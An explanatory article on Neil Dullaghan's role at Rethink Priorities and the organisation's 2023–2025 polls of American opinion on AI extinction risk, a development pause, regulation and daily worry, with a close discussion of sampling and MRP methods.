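# Neil Dullaghan and Rethink Priorities' polling on AI risk and regulation

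## Who Neil Dullaghan is and who wrote the AI polls

Neil Dullaghan is a political scientist who worked from 2018 to 2025 at Rethink Priorities, a US think tank that studies animal welfare, AI, global health and public attitudes. Between 2023 and 2025, Rethink Priorities ran several surveys of American opinion on AI, with topics including the risk of human extinction, a pause in development and government regulation. Dullaghan's colleagues, mainly Jamie Elsey and David Moss, wrote them while he worked on farmed animals. He did write about attitudes to AI risk in the effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. He also ran a polling experiment on slaughterhouse bans that is relevant to how much to trust polls like the AI surveys.

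Dullaghan has a BA in international relations from Dublin City University, an MPhil in European politics and society from Oxford and a doctorate in political and social science from the European University Institute. His profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, also lists research assistant posts at Oxford, work at a behavioural science think tank and a job managing political data for WeVoteUSA, an online voter platform.

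Dullaghan became a senior research manager on Rethink Priorities' animal welfare team and specialised in European Union policy. He wrote about whether member states follow EU animal welfare law, about farmed fish, and about cultured meat, which is grown from cells. For one piece he collected 273 predictions about cultured meat. Of the 84 whose deadlines had passed, nine were correct.

All of Dullaghan's profiles list him at the EA Animal Welfare Fund, a grantmaker where he had been a part-time fund manager since 2022, but they give different titles. The Centre for Effective Altruism's page on him gives Senior Fund Manager, and an earlier version of his forum profile gives Program Officer. The newest version, which lists a post from August 2026, gives Senior Program Officer, which is probably his current title. He also wrote *The Compassion Mandate*, on the EU's leadership in farmed animal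 welfare.

### The AI polls and the people behind them

The topics of the 2023 polls came from two public appeals. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

The second appeal, in May, was a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), another non-profit. Prominent people in AI companies and universities signed it. It called for the world to treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no law, agency or halt, so a person could agree with all of it and still oppose the pause. Critics soon replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which the site fast.ai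 published on 31 May. They granted that recent progress might have raised the odds of a rogue AI system wiping out humanity, but they thought other risks from AI were as important and much more urgent.

Rethink Priorities polled the public on both appeals. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports the first poll, which asked about the pause and a federal regulator. It took place in April, but the exact day is unclear because the Rethink Priorities forum version gives both the 14th and the 21st. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports the second poll, which followed within days of the CAIS statement. For the third, Moss and Sleegers (2023) asked a new group of people to explain their answers in their own words, as reported in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*.

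After that, the AI questions moved into Pulse, a large repeated survey of US adults that also covers charitable giving and other causes. Elsey and Moss reported the first wave in *Pulse 2024* (2024) and the second in *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (2025).

| Survey | People | Subject | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | Pause, regulation, worry, extinction risk | Elsey and Moss wrote the report; Will McAuliffe worked with them on the survey design |
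| June 2023 | 2,407 US adults | CAIS statement, chance of extinction by 2100, worry | Elsey and Moss |
| Published August 2023 | 1,101 recruits, of whom 342 disagreed with the statement | Reasons for disagreeing | Moss wrote the report; Lance Bush did the first coding of the answers; Willem Sleegers made the plots |
| Pulse, July to September 2024 | 4,890 US adults | Worry, rival stances on AI | Elsey and Moss |
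| Pulse, February to April 2025 | About 5,600 US adults | Worry, rival stances on AI | Elsey did the analysis and writing; Moss edited and reviewed |

Dullaghan is not named in these credits or among the reviewers thanked in the 2023 reports, who include Peter Wildeford and Renan Araujo. Rethink Priorities' September 2023 press release, *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*, gives the same attributions, naming Moss and Elsey for the first two studies and Moss and Sleegers for the third. That month an interviewer introduced Dullaghan, in *Neil Dullaghan on the politics of animal welfare and EU*, as a member of the farmed animal welfare team. He may have contributed informally, but nothing in the credits supports calling him an author of the AI polls.

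The mix-up is easy to understand, because Dullaghan did poll Americans on other topics. Rethink Priorities' page on him lists about two dozen pieces of research, including surveys on insect farming and on methods of slaughtering chickens, but no AI polls.

Rethink Priorities describes itself as independent and non-partisan, and says it does not poll for candidates or parties. But it exists to inform funders and charities, many of them close to effective altruism, where concern about AI is common, so bias on that subject is still a concern. AI Impacts, a research group that follows opinion on AI, notes in a comparison of polls that Rethink Priorities "may have agendas too". This isn't evidence that the questions were slanted, but it is a reason to read their wording, which Rethink Priorities published alongside the results for most of these surveys.

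### Where the respondents came from

All three 2023 studies used opt-in samples from Prolific, an online pool of people who sign up to answer surveys for small payments. Nobody knows what chance a given American had of being included, and people who join Prolific may differ from neighbours of the same age and income in ways the census doesn't record. In a probability sample, the pollster selects people, typically from a nearly complete list of households, so nearly every adult has a known chance of being invited. The surveys in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) use a panel of that kind.

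For the June poll, Elsey and Moss advertised only "A survey about current attitudes", so that people with a special interest in AI couldn't seek it out. The survey took about four minutes, paid £0.60 and included two attention checks. Of the 2,503 people who responded, 2,407 completed it, met the criteria and passed both checks. Elsey and Moss set no quotas for age, sex or anything else.

They used multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) to estimate the views of US adults from those 2,407 people's answers. They first built a statistical model of how answers vary with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. The model predicts an answer for each combination of those traits, and the analysts weight each prediction by that combination's share of the adult population, which they take mostly from census data. If young graduates are twice as common on Prolific as in the country,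 their answers still inform the model, but the final estimate weights them by their actual share of the population.

MRP can correct for imbalances in the traits it models, but it can't do much about differences between people who join Prolific and otherwise similar people who never would. Internet use is the obvious example. Elsey and Moss cite a 2021 Pew figure that around 7% of US adults never go online. They tried a second weighting that included how often respondents used the internet, and the results barely changed. No online poll can reach people who are wholly offline, but Elsey and Moss point out that such a small group would need extremely different opinions to shift a national estimate by much. I would worry less about subtler differences between people who join and people who don't if a probability sample had been asked the same questions in the same week.

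The August 2023 study was unweighted. Moss and Sleegers rightly warn against comparing its percentages with those of the earlier polls, since it was about the reasons people give, not how many Americans hold them.

### Dullaghan's own surveys of effective altruists

Two survey reports that deal with AI risk do credit Dullaghan. Both are based on the EA Survey, a recurring questionnaire for people who identify with effective altruism. At the time, the survey was a project of Rethink Charity, a related organisation, and Rethink Priorities researchers did the analysis. Moss, Dullaghan and Kim Cuddington wrote the report on causes in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*. Dullaghan (2020) wrote the cause prioritization report in the *EA Survey 2019 Series*, with contributions from Cuddington and comments from Moss, who later co-wrote the AI polls.

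The 2019 survey had 2,513 self-identified effective altruists, about four fifths of whom answered the questions on causes. They rated each cause on a five-point scale, from deserving no resources to being the top priority, and could give the top rating to more than one. Global poverty got the most "top priority" ratings, followed by climate change and then AI risk. In 2018 AI risk had been ahead of climate change. Dullaghan attached little importance to the switch, because the gap was small and the survey did not follow the same people from year to year, so the switch may only reflect a change in who responded.

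AI risk's ranking also depended on how he counted. By average rating, it ranked above climate change. When respondents had to choose a single broad cause from a short list, 40.8% chose the long-term future and the reduction of catastrophic and existential risk, more than chose global poverty. Vote-splitting partly explains the difference, because the detailed list had separate entries for AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks, and people who care about the far future spread their top ratings among them.

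When they had to choose, 85% of the people who had given AI risk top priority moved to the long-term future, but so did 46% of those who had put climate change first, so the 40.8% is not a measure of concern about AI.

Dullaghan also looked at who prioritised AI risk. The largest association was with membership of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning whose users discussed dangers from AI long before the subject was fashionable. Members had 2.5 times the odds of giving AI risk top priority (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.4), holding the other variables in the model constant. If a quarter of some group of non-members gave AI risk top priority, their odds would be one to three, and multiplying those odds by 2.5 gives a probability of about 45% for comparable members. People who had come to effective altruism through 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, had 1.9 times the odds of giving AI risk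 top priority.

He strongly warned about the limits of these results. The models behind these ratios explained only 2 to 11% of the variation in how people rated causes, and a separate model of the forced choice explained about 15%, so most of what makes one effective altruist worry about AI and another about malaria was not in the data. The models also assumed that each predictor, such as LessWrong membership, has the same effect at every step of the five-point scale. Dullaghan thought this was very likely false for some variables, making the associations look more consistent than they were. Many of the predictors also overlapped, because the same people tend to belong to LessWrong, read the EA Forum and get careers advice.

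The survey report made only a heavily hedged suggestion that people drift towards AI risk as they get more involved. Another result gave this some support, as 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining the community, most of them away from global poverty. But a survey taken at one moment can't separate people whose minds the community changed from people who got deeply involved because they already cared about AI.

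A commenter, Gregory Lewis, pointed out a slip in how Dullaghan explained statistical significance. Dullaghan had written that when a result is significant, a researcher can act as if there is a real difference and be wrong no more than 5% of the time. But a p-value is the chance of getting data at least this extreme if there were no real difference. It is not the chance that there is no difference, which also depends on how plausible a difference was beforehand. Dullaghan accepted the distinction, said he had adapted the phrase from the methodologist Daniel Lakens, and acknowledged that the caveat he had added was perhaps incorrect. The slip did not affect the estimates.

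Other people wrote the later reports on causes: Moss and Schmiess for *EA Survey 2020*, Elsey and Moss (2024) for the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and Pedersen and Moss for *EA Survey 2024*. By the 2024 survey, AI risk had caught up with global health and poverty at the top, and 35% of respondents called it a top priority, compared with 30% for global health and poverty. The American public's views were very different. In the April 2023 poll, only about 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction.

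## What the two 2023 polls found on a pause, regulation and extinction

In the same April 2023 poll, about half of Americans supported a pause in some kinds of AI research and 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI. So people could want limits on AI without seeing it as the main threat to humanity. Elsey and Moss sampled 2,523 people on Prolific, of whom 2,444 finished the survey and passed its attention checks. They modelled several questions on earlier polls by other organisations to test whether those results would hold up with new respondents and somewhat different wording.

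| Question, April 2023 | Estimate for US adults |
|---|---|
| Pause in some kinds of AI research | 51% support, 25% oppose, 20% neutral, 4% don't know |
| Regulation by a federal agency, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs | 70% yes, 21% no, 9% don't know |
| Human extinction from AI within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Human extinction from AI within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
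| Most likely cause of human extinction | 42% nuclear war, 4% AI |
| AI eventually becoming more intelligent than people | 67% at least moderately likely, 15% not at all likely |
| Overall effect of AI | 48% more good than harm, 31% more harm than good, 19% an even balance, 2% no opinion |

### The pause and the regulator

Before asking about the pause, Elsey and Moss told respondents that some technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for one, and briefly gave the opposing view of others. The 51% support they then found is a little below the 58 to 61% in polls that month by the polling company YouGov, which used different wordings.

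Support for a regulator was 19 points higher than support for a pause (70% against 51%), partly because the two questions offered different answer options. A fifth of people took the neutral option on the pause, while the regulator question offered only yes, no and don't know. Among people who took a side, 67% supported the pause and 77% wanted the regulator, a gap of 10 points. It's also unclear what people thought they were endorsing. The FDA decides whether a company may sell a new drug at all, and a regulator with that power over AI models would be strict. Some respondents surely had this in mind, but others may have thought they were endorsing only some government oversight of AI.

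Women supported both measures more than men did. The difference was large for the pause, which men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose. The oldest respondents were the most supportive of a pause. Democrats were more likely than Republicans and independents to want a regulator, but party made no clear difference to support for the pause. Elsey and Moss suggest this may be because people imagined AI companies pausing voluntarily, without government involvement, or because some disliked the FDA as a model for the regulator. They didn't test either explanation. Supporters of the pause outnumbered opponents in every subgroup they looked at.

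### What went with support for a pause

Belief in extinction can't fully explain these answers, because the groups most in favour of a pause were not the most convinced of the danger. Older people were the least inclined to think extinction from AI at all likely, yet they supported a pause the most. Women were more doubtful than men that AI would ever become more intelligent than people, but they were also more in favour of a pause.

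Elsey and Moss looked at this more directly with regression models, which estimate how an answer varies with one attitude while holding constant the other attitudes and age, sex, race, region, education, income and party. People who expected more harm from AI, worried about it more or thought extinction within 50 years more likely were all more likely to support a pause. People who clearly expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause and were also more likely to reject a regulator. Worry and belief in extinction were only weakly and unreliably connected with wanting a regulator.

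These are correlations from a single survey, so they don't show that persuading someone of the risk of extinction would make them support a pause. The question about good and harm is also broad. Someone who expects more harm than good might be thinking of lost jobs, fake videos, extinction or all three, and Elsey and Moss acknowledge that the question may simply measure how people feel about AI in general.

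### AI among other causes of extinction

Most people in April 2023 thought extinction from AI was only slightly likely or not at all likely, over both 10 and 50 years, and "not at all likely" was the most common answer. Yet two thirds thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people. These include the roughly 10% who chose "It already is more intelligent than people", an answer option that AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) records in its running list of polls. Many researchers who worry about extinction do so mainly because machines may outthink people, but a large part of the public evidently expected such machines without expecting them to cause extinction.

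When respondents had to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war, 27% climate change, 9% an asteroid, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to choose climate change, and Republicans were more likely to choose nuclear war. About 6% of Republicans chose AI, compared with 3% of Democrats. Someone who chose climate change could not also report a fear of AI, so these figures don't show that Republicans were twice as concerned about AI.

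The same problem affects the 4%, which shows that few people put AI first but not how many took it seriously. In the discussion under the forum version of the report, one of the Rethink Priorities authors pointed out that AI could be many people's second choice, in which case it would rank much higher if people rated every risk separately. Another comment suggested that some respondents may have chosen the danger that people on their political side are supposed to fear, without thinking much about what might literally kill everyone. The large party difference on climate change makes that plausible.

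### Agreement with the CAIS statement

On 2 and 3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities showed the CAIS statement to the 2,407 people in its second poll. It asked each person, in random order, how far they agreed with the statement and how far they supported it. An estimated 59% agreed, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral, while 58% supported it, 22% opposed it and 18% were neutral. People aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree, but a majority of every age group supported the statement.

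The statement proposes no particular measure, so the 59% support for it doesn't necessarily add to the April results as evidence that Americans want AI restricted. A supporter might want more safety research, an international treaty, or nothing that would slow down a product they use. Rethink Priorities makes this point and adds that people who reject the statement may still want AI regulated. Someone who wants strict rules because of fraud or unemployment, for example, may disagree with comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and would then be counted in the 26%.

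The two polls also don't show how many of the people who agreed would back a pause, because different people answered each poll and the published June results include no question about a pause or a regulator. The June survey had three more questions about AI, but Rethink Priorities withheld them for private analysis.

### The chance of extinction by 2100

In April people chose from verbal options such as "moderately likely", but in June Rethink Priorities asked for the probability, in per cent, that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26%, the median was 15% and the most common was around 1%. An estimated 13% of people would answer exactly zero.

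The mean is so much higher than the other figures because a minority gave very high answers, and nobody could answer below zero to balance them. For example, the ten invented answers 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 48, 60 and 85% have a mean of 26%, a median of 15% and a most common value of 1%, much as in the poll. Six of the ten are below the mean, and without the three highest answers the mean would drop to just under 10%. A headline saying that Americans see a 26% chance of extinction would therefore make the typical American seem much gloomier than most respondents were. Rethink Priorities recommends showing the whole distribution, which is good advice for any question like this.

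Rethink Priorities used an additional model to estimate that 13% would answer exactly zero, and it gives the most common answer, 1%, only approximately. These two figures are therefore not enough to conclude that more people would answer 1% than 0%.

Even the median of 15% is hard to take literally. In April, by Rethink Priorities' account, about 66% of the public had considered extinction from AI "not at all likely". The April questions looked at most 50 years ahead, while 2100 was 77 years away, but I doubt that this explains most of the difference. People who had never thought about the probability had to come up with one on the spot, and some of the high answers may just mean "I have no idea". Rethink Priorities warns that respondents may not have understood what their percentages implied, and that a different question or set of options could have changed the answers a lot.

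AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) goes further, arguing that people's true estimates, if they have any, must be much lower than 15% because they consider several other risks bigger. That doesn't strictly follow, since someone could rank AI last by giving nuclear war 30%, climate change 20% and AI 15%. But that would put the chance of extinction this century at 65%, and hardly anyone makes decisions about retirement savings or having children as if they believed that. So the argument is probably right about the beliefs people act on, even if it doesn't prove that they would write down a smaller number.

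For comparison, Rethink Priorities cites estimates that the blogger Scott Alexander collected from people who think about AI professionally or at least a lot. These ranged from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and 3% for the philosopher Will MacAskill to more than 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk. The median in a survey of AI researchers was around 5 to 10%. Rethink Priorities concludes that the public's estimates were not obviously at odds with these. That is true, but the range is so wide that almost any public estimate would have been close to someone's.

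### What people thought others believed

Respondents might also have hidden their real views to avoid seeming unhinged for fearing AI or naive for not fearing it. In April Elsey and Moss tried to check for this by asking respondents to estimate what share of the US population would consider extinction from AI within 10 years at least moderately likely. They reasoned that people have less reason to misstate others' views than their own, so a large gap between these estimates and the direct answers could suggest concealment.

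The gap was small. About 64% of people guessed between 0 and 20% of the population, and the most popular band was 0 to 10%, which contains the 9% from the direct question. Because respondents had chosen bands instead of exact numbers, Elsey and Moss estimated the averages by fitting a beta distribution (a smooth curve that can take many shapes between 0 and 100%) to the answers. This gave a mean guess of 18% and a median of 13%.

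Taken at face value, this would mean that people slightly understated their own belief in extinction. Elsey and Moss offer two other explanations, that people overestimate how worried others are and that the question was unfamiliar, and they say their data can't separate the three. Careless guesses alone would also push the mean upwards, even if everyone reported their own beliefs honestly. If the true share is 9%, a random guess can be at most 9 points too low but up to 91 points too high.

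Rothschild and Wolfers (2016), in *Forecasting Elections*, found that asking voters who they expect to win gives better forecasts than asking who they will vote for. Voters hear friends and relatives talk about elections, so their expectations contain information about more people than themselves. But few Americans in April 2023 can have known what their neighbours thought about extinction from AI.

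### How MRP turns a sample into a national estimate

All these percentages depend on multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which predicts an answer for each combination of traits, or "cell", and weights it by the cell's share of the population. Kennedy and Gelman (2019), in *Know your population and know your model*, write the weighting step as a formula:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_j N_j\,\hat{p}_j}{\sum_j N_j}$$

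Here $N_j$ is the number of adults in cell $j$ and $\hat{p}_j$ is the predicted share of them who support, say, a pause.

Here is an invented example with education as the only trait. Graduates make up 60% of the sample but 36% of the population. Support for a pause is 48% among graduates and 54% among everyone else. The raw result is 0.60 × 48 + 0.40 × 54 = 50.4%. With the population's proportions, it becomes 0.36 × 48 + 0.64 × 54 = 51.8%. The sample has far too many graduates, but the estimate moves by only 1.4 points because support in the two groups differs by only 6 points.

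With two cells, nobody would need a model. The real polls used many more traits, including region and the state's Republican vote share in 2020. The 50 states and Washington DC, two sexes, five age bands, four levels of education and three party groups would already make 6,120 cells, more than twice the number of respondents, so most cells would be empty. The multilevel part of MRP deals with this by letting small cells borrow from the rest of the sample. Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella (2025), in *Making Online Polls More Accurate*, give a simplified formula:

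$$\text{estimate for a cell} = \frac{\text{cell average} + \delta \times \text{overall average}}{1+\delta}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{n_c\,\sigma_Y^2}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of respondents in the cell, $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance of their answers, and $\sigma_Y^2$ is the variance of averages between cells. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three of the four people in a cell (75%) support a pause, that overall support is 51%, and that the variances are 0.25 within the cell and 0.01 between cells. Then δ is 6.25 and the estimate for the cell is about 54%. If the cell had 400 people and the same 75% support, δ would be about 0.06 and the estimate would be about 74%. The formula pulls the smaller cell closer to overall support because four answers are weaker evidence than 400 that a group is unusual.

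Elsey and Moss took the cell sizes from the Census Bureau's 2020 American Community Survey. That survey doesn't record party, so they estimated each cell's party make-up from a large 2020 election study. The party adjustment in 2023 therefore relied on estimates of the electorate from three years earlier.

### What the adjustment can't fix

MRP assumes that people outside the sample would answer like people in it who share the traits included in the model. Kennedy and Gelman tried the method on a simulated university where they knew the correct answer, an average of 26.7 on a scale of maths anxiety. Their unrepresentative sample averaged 28.4, and MRP brought the estimate to 25.9, which is closer but too low. They had measured the traits that mattered in that simulation, but reweighting a real poll can't correct for traits that nobody measured.

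A big sample doesn't help either. The magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to its poll on the 1936 presidential election and still got the winner wrong, as Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2013) note. They used MRP to get accurate forecasts of the 2012 election from a poll of Xbox players, and Elsey and Moss cite that work in support of their method. But according to Arletti and colleagues, adjustment works best when the traits it uses strongly predict the answer. Party strongly predicts how someone will vote, but in April 2023 it barely predicted whether someone wanted a pause in AI research, so success with elections is only modest evidence that adjustment works for AI. There is also no later event that will reveal how many Americans supported a pause in April 2023, so the estimate can't be checked the way an election forecast can.

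The margins of error reflect uncertainty within the model. They don't cover differences between Prolific users and other Americans that the model leaves out. If there are such differences, the true share of people answering exactly zero, for example, could easily be outside the estimated range of 11.1 to 14.6%.

Elsey and Moss reweighted the results by internet use and also found that people who went online less tended to be more concerned about AI. If the polls are off for this reason, they probably understate concern. The 7% of adults who never went online may differ in the same direction. Perrin and Atske (2021), in *7% of Americans don't use the internet. Who are they?*, found that a quarter of people aged 65 and over were offline, and older poll respondents were the most supportive of a pause. Still, if 51% of online adults supported a pause, national support would be between about 47%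 (if no offline adults did) and 54% (if all of them did).

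## Why people disagreed, and how worry changed from 2023 to 2025

About a quarter of Americans disagreed with the CAIS statement in a June 2023 poll, but the poll couldn't show why. So Rethink Priorities asked a new group of people to explain their answers in their own words, and the most common reason for disagreeing was that other problems mattered more. It also asked about daily worry about AI in four surveys between 2023 and 2025. The share of adults who worried only a little or not at all fell from 72% to 56%, and most of the change came before the 2025 survey.

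### What the people who disagreed wrote

Moss and Sleegers recruited 1,101 US adults on Prolific, leaving out anyone who had taken one of the earlier AI surveys. Each person rated their agreement with the CAIS statement and then briefly explained the rating. Lance Bush sorted the comments of the 342 people who disagreed into themes, and Moss reviewed them and coded them a second time. A comment could count towards several themes, but only if it made each point explicitly. For example, writing that AI was nothing to worry about did not count as denying that it would cause extinction. So the percentages show how many people raised each point, and more would probably have agreed with it if asked.

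| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 123 |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | 80 |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 74 |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5% | 17 |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 10 |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | 2 |

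Many of the people who put other priorities first objected to the statement's comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote. The statement calls for AI to be a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, which could mean that AI is equally important, is roughly the same kind of problem, or just deserves some attention too. People who took it to mean "equally important" could reject the statement and still want governments to act on AI. Others named another priority, most often climate change. Climate change also came up much more often than AI when Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults in 2024 for three likely causes of human extinction, without suggesting any. An estimated 58% of British adults would name climate change and 9% would name AI.

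Some people who rejected the extinction concern were still worried about AI. One thought governments using it against their own people was a much greater danger than a rogue system. The people who said "not yet" often treated the weakness of current AI as enough reason not to make it a priority. That only follows if AI won't become dangerous soon, or if there will be time to respond once it does. Some wrote that any danger was decades or even a century away, but many left such assumptions unstated. One person cited Siri's inability to reliably take down a text message. Answers like that depend on what AI could do in August 2023, so they are probably the most outdated.

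Most people who expected humans to stay in control said that people program AI, so it can only do what they tell it. A few cited regulation instead. The comments about benefits were more mixed, and one person who disagreed with the statement also wrote that AI needs controlling "like nuclear weapons".

Rethink Priorities' September 2023 press release misreports one of these results. It says that 7.9% of those who disagreed thought AI was not yet a threat, but the correct figure is 21.6%. The 7.9% is the share who mentioned both "not yet" and "other priorities".

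Moss and Sleegers note that people mentioned those two themes together more often than any other pair. The 7.9% overlap is about what we would expect if the themes were unrelated (36% of 21.6% is 7.8%), but it is high given that people mostly gave only one reason. For example, only 1.5% combined "not yet" with "not extinction", when chance would give about 5%. The overlap also fits the many comments saying that other threats were more immediate.

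### How much the stated reasons can tell us

The ranking of reasons depends heavily on who was in the unweighted sample. Half of the 342 respondents were aged 30 or under, making the sample much younger than the American adult population. Among the younger half, 43.3% mentioned other priorities and 19.1% said AI wouldn't cause extinction. Among the older half, the figures were 27.8% and 28.4%. "Other priorities" was therefore far ahead only among the younger half, and might have had little or no lead in a sample with a more typical spread of ages.

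The age comparisons were exploratory. Moss and Sleegers looked for differences across several groups and themes without predicting them in advance, and making more comparisons raises the chance of finding a difference by luck. A common correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.006 for eight themes. The age difference on other priorities meets that threshold (p = 0.0027), but the one on extinction does not (p = 0.048). Counting the comparisons by other traits would lower the threshold further.

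People may also not know why they hold a view and may supply a plausible reason afterwards. Someone who dislikes alarm about technology might write about climate change instead. A person with several objections might still disagree after hearing a good answer to the one they wrote down. This matters because Moss and Sleegers use the comments to suggest how advocates might talk about AI risk, for example by explaining why preparation can't wait. They recommend testing such messages in experiments. Without those tests, there is little reason to assume that answering the common objections would persuade many people.

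They did not code the comments of people who agreed, many of whom just repeated that AI was risky. In a later discussion under Elsey and Moss's report on the 2024 survey, Moss said that some people who agreed had mentioned warnings from technology experts, the film *Terminator* or how fast AI seemed to be learning.

### Daily worry in four surveys

Elsey and Moss asked people how much they worried, in their daily lives, about AI's negative effects on their own lives and on society. An earlier poll by another company had asked how concerned people were that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities thought that question was ambiguous, because someone who was "very concerned" could think the outcome likely, think it would be terrible, or feel anxious about it. Its own surveys therefore asked about worry and likelihood separately.

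| Worry about AI in daily life | April 2023 | June 2023 | July to September 2024 | February to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27% | 24% | 19% | 19% |
| Only a little bit | 45% | 44% | 41% | 37% |
| A fair amount | 21% | 24% | 27% | 29% |
| A lot or nearly all the time | 7% | 8% | 14% | 15% |

The last row's figures for June 2023 and 2025 are 100% minus the other answers, and the 2024 column adds up to 101% because of rounding. Rethink Priorities' *Pulse* report on the 2024 wave gives 44% for "only a little bit" in April 2023, one point lower than the table, presumably also because of rounding.

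Most people still worried little about AI in 2025, but the share who worried at least a fair amount had grown from 28% in 2023 to 44%. It's hard to say whether 44% is a lot, because the reports give no equivalent figures for daily worry about crime, money or health.

A rise in worry doesn't necessarily mean that more people think extinction is likely. In April 2023, worry was more closely associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good than it was with thinking extinction likely. Elsey and Moss suggest that people find it easier to imagine losing a job than the end of humanity, and may spend more time thinking about problems they could do something about. The published Pulse results can't show whether belief in likely extinction also grew, because they don't repeat the 2023 questions about it.

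The 2025 report is inconsistent about race. The summary lists white adults among the groups who worried more, but the main text reports more worry among non-white adults. The main text is probably right, since it also discusses why Asian American respondents worried more than white respondents. Both the summary and the main text report more worry among women, Democrats and people with lower incomes.

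### What a probability of superiority of 0.59 means

To compare whole sets of answers, Elsey and Moss used the probability of superiority. Pick one person at random from the 2025 survey and one from the April 2023 survey. The measure is the chance that the first person worries more, plus half the chance that both give the same answer:

$$PS = P(\text{2025} > \text{2023}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{2025} = \text{2023})$$

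If the two sets of answers were identical, the result would be 0.5. The percentages in the table are enough to work out the real value. The person from 2025 worries more in these cases:

- They answer "only a little bit" (37%) and the person from 2023 answers "not at all" (27%). The chance of this is 0.37 × 0.27, or 10.0%.
- They answer "a fair amount" (29%) and the person from 2023 gives one of the two lower answers (72%), which has a chance of 20.9%.
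- They give one of the top two answers (15%) and the person from 2023 gives a lower one (93%), which has a chance of 13.9%.

These add up to 44.8% when the individual steps aren't rounded. The chance of a tie is 0.19 × 0.27 + 0.37 × 0.45 + 0.29 × 0.21 + 0.15 × 0.07, or 28.9%. Adding half of that to 44.8% gives 59.3%, which matches the reported 0.59. In the remaining 26% of pairs, the person from 2023 worries more.

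Elsey and Moss misread this number in the 2025 report. They write that 57 to 59% of US adults would be expected to report more worry in 2025 than they would have in 2023 (the 57% comes from the comparison with June 2023). But the measure compares pairs of different people, so it can't show how many individuals changed their minds. The change could have come from as few as 16% of adults. The April 2023 column would match the 2025 column exactly if 8% of adults had moved from "not at all" to "a fair amount", another 8% had moved from "only a little bit" to one of the top answers, and nobody else had changed their answer. The real number who changed may well be higher, with some people becoming less worried, but only repeated interviews with the same people could show that.

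### Whether worry has levelled off

The largest fall in the share who worried little, from 68% to 60%, came between June 2023 and the first wave of Pulse. Rethink Priorities switched from Prolific respondents to CloudResearch's panels at the same time. If people on Prolific were calmer about AI than similar people on the new panels, some of the apparent rise in worry came from the switch, and weighting by age, income or party wouldn't remove the difference. Among Prolific respondents, the probability of superiority between April and June 2023 was only 0.52, and Elsey and Moss could not rule out that worry had stayed the same. The surveys are therefore better evidence that worry rose than of how much it rose.

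After the 2025 wave, Rethink Priorities suggested that worry might be stabilising as people got used to AI. Answers barely changed between the two Pulse waves, with a probability of superiority of 0.51 (range 0.50 to 0.52), where 0.50 means no difference. In Rethink Priorities' companion report on charitable causes, people's ratings of the importance of ten causes, including AI risk, also didn't reliably change between the waves.

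But the share who worried little or not at all kept falling about as fast as before. It dropped 8 points in the roughly 14 months before the first wave and another 4 in the following seven months. The two measures give different impressions because nearly all the recent movement was from "only a little bit" to "a fair amount", while the share who didn't worry at all stayed at 19%. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, based on a June 2026 survey, reports that young adults' concern has continued to rise, which also makes a lasting plateau look less likely.

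A third wave of Pulse, planned for later in 2025, was supposed to help settle the matter, but Rethink Priorities doesn't appear to have published one by December 2026. *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (Davis, Greig and colleagues, November 2025) lists only the second wave among the organisation's achievements and does not include a third among the survey projects needing funding.

The cause of the rise is also unknown. Elsey and Moss mention the spread of tools such as ChatGPT and media coverage of AI's downsides, but Moss said the surveys hadn't directly examined why worry was increasing. Rethink Priorities originally wanted to run Pulse every month, which would have let it compare answers before and after events such as a new model release. Because of funding changes, it planned a quarterly survey instead, but the first two waves ended up about seven months apart.

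### Concern about catastrophe and everyday harms

Pulse respondents also rated their agreement with several views about AI on a scale from −3 to +3. In 2025, 2,818 people answered these questions. Elsey and Moss showed half of them the plain statement about ethics and the other half a version that contrasted ethical problems with more speculative dangers.

| View, 2025 | Average agreement |
|---|---|
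| Ethics: problems such as biased algorithms and privacy violations are a concern | 1.4 |
| Significant danger: AI could seriously endanger humanity | 1.2 |
| Ethics over speculation: the focus should be on ethical problems, not speculative harms | 1.0 |
| Acceleration: AI should develop faster for its benefits, instead of people focusing on its risks | −0.3 |

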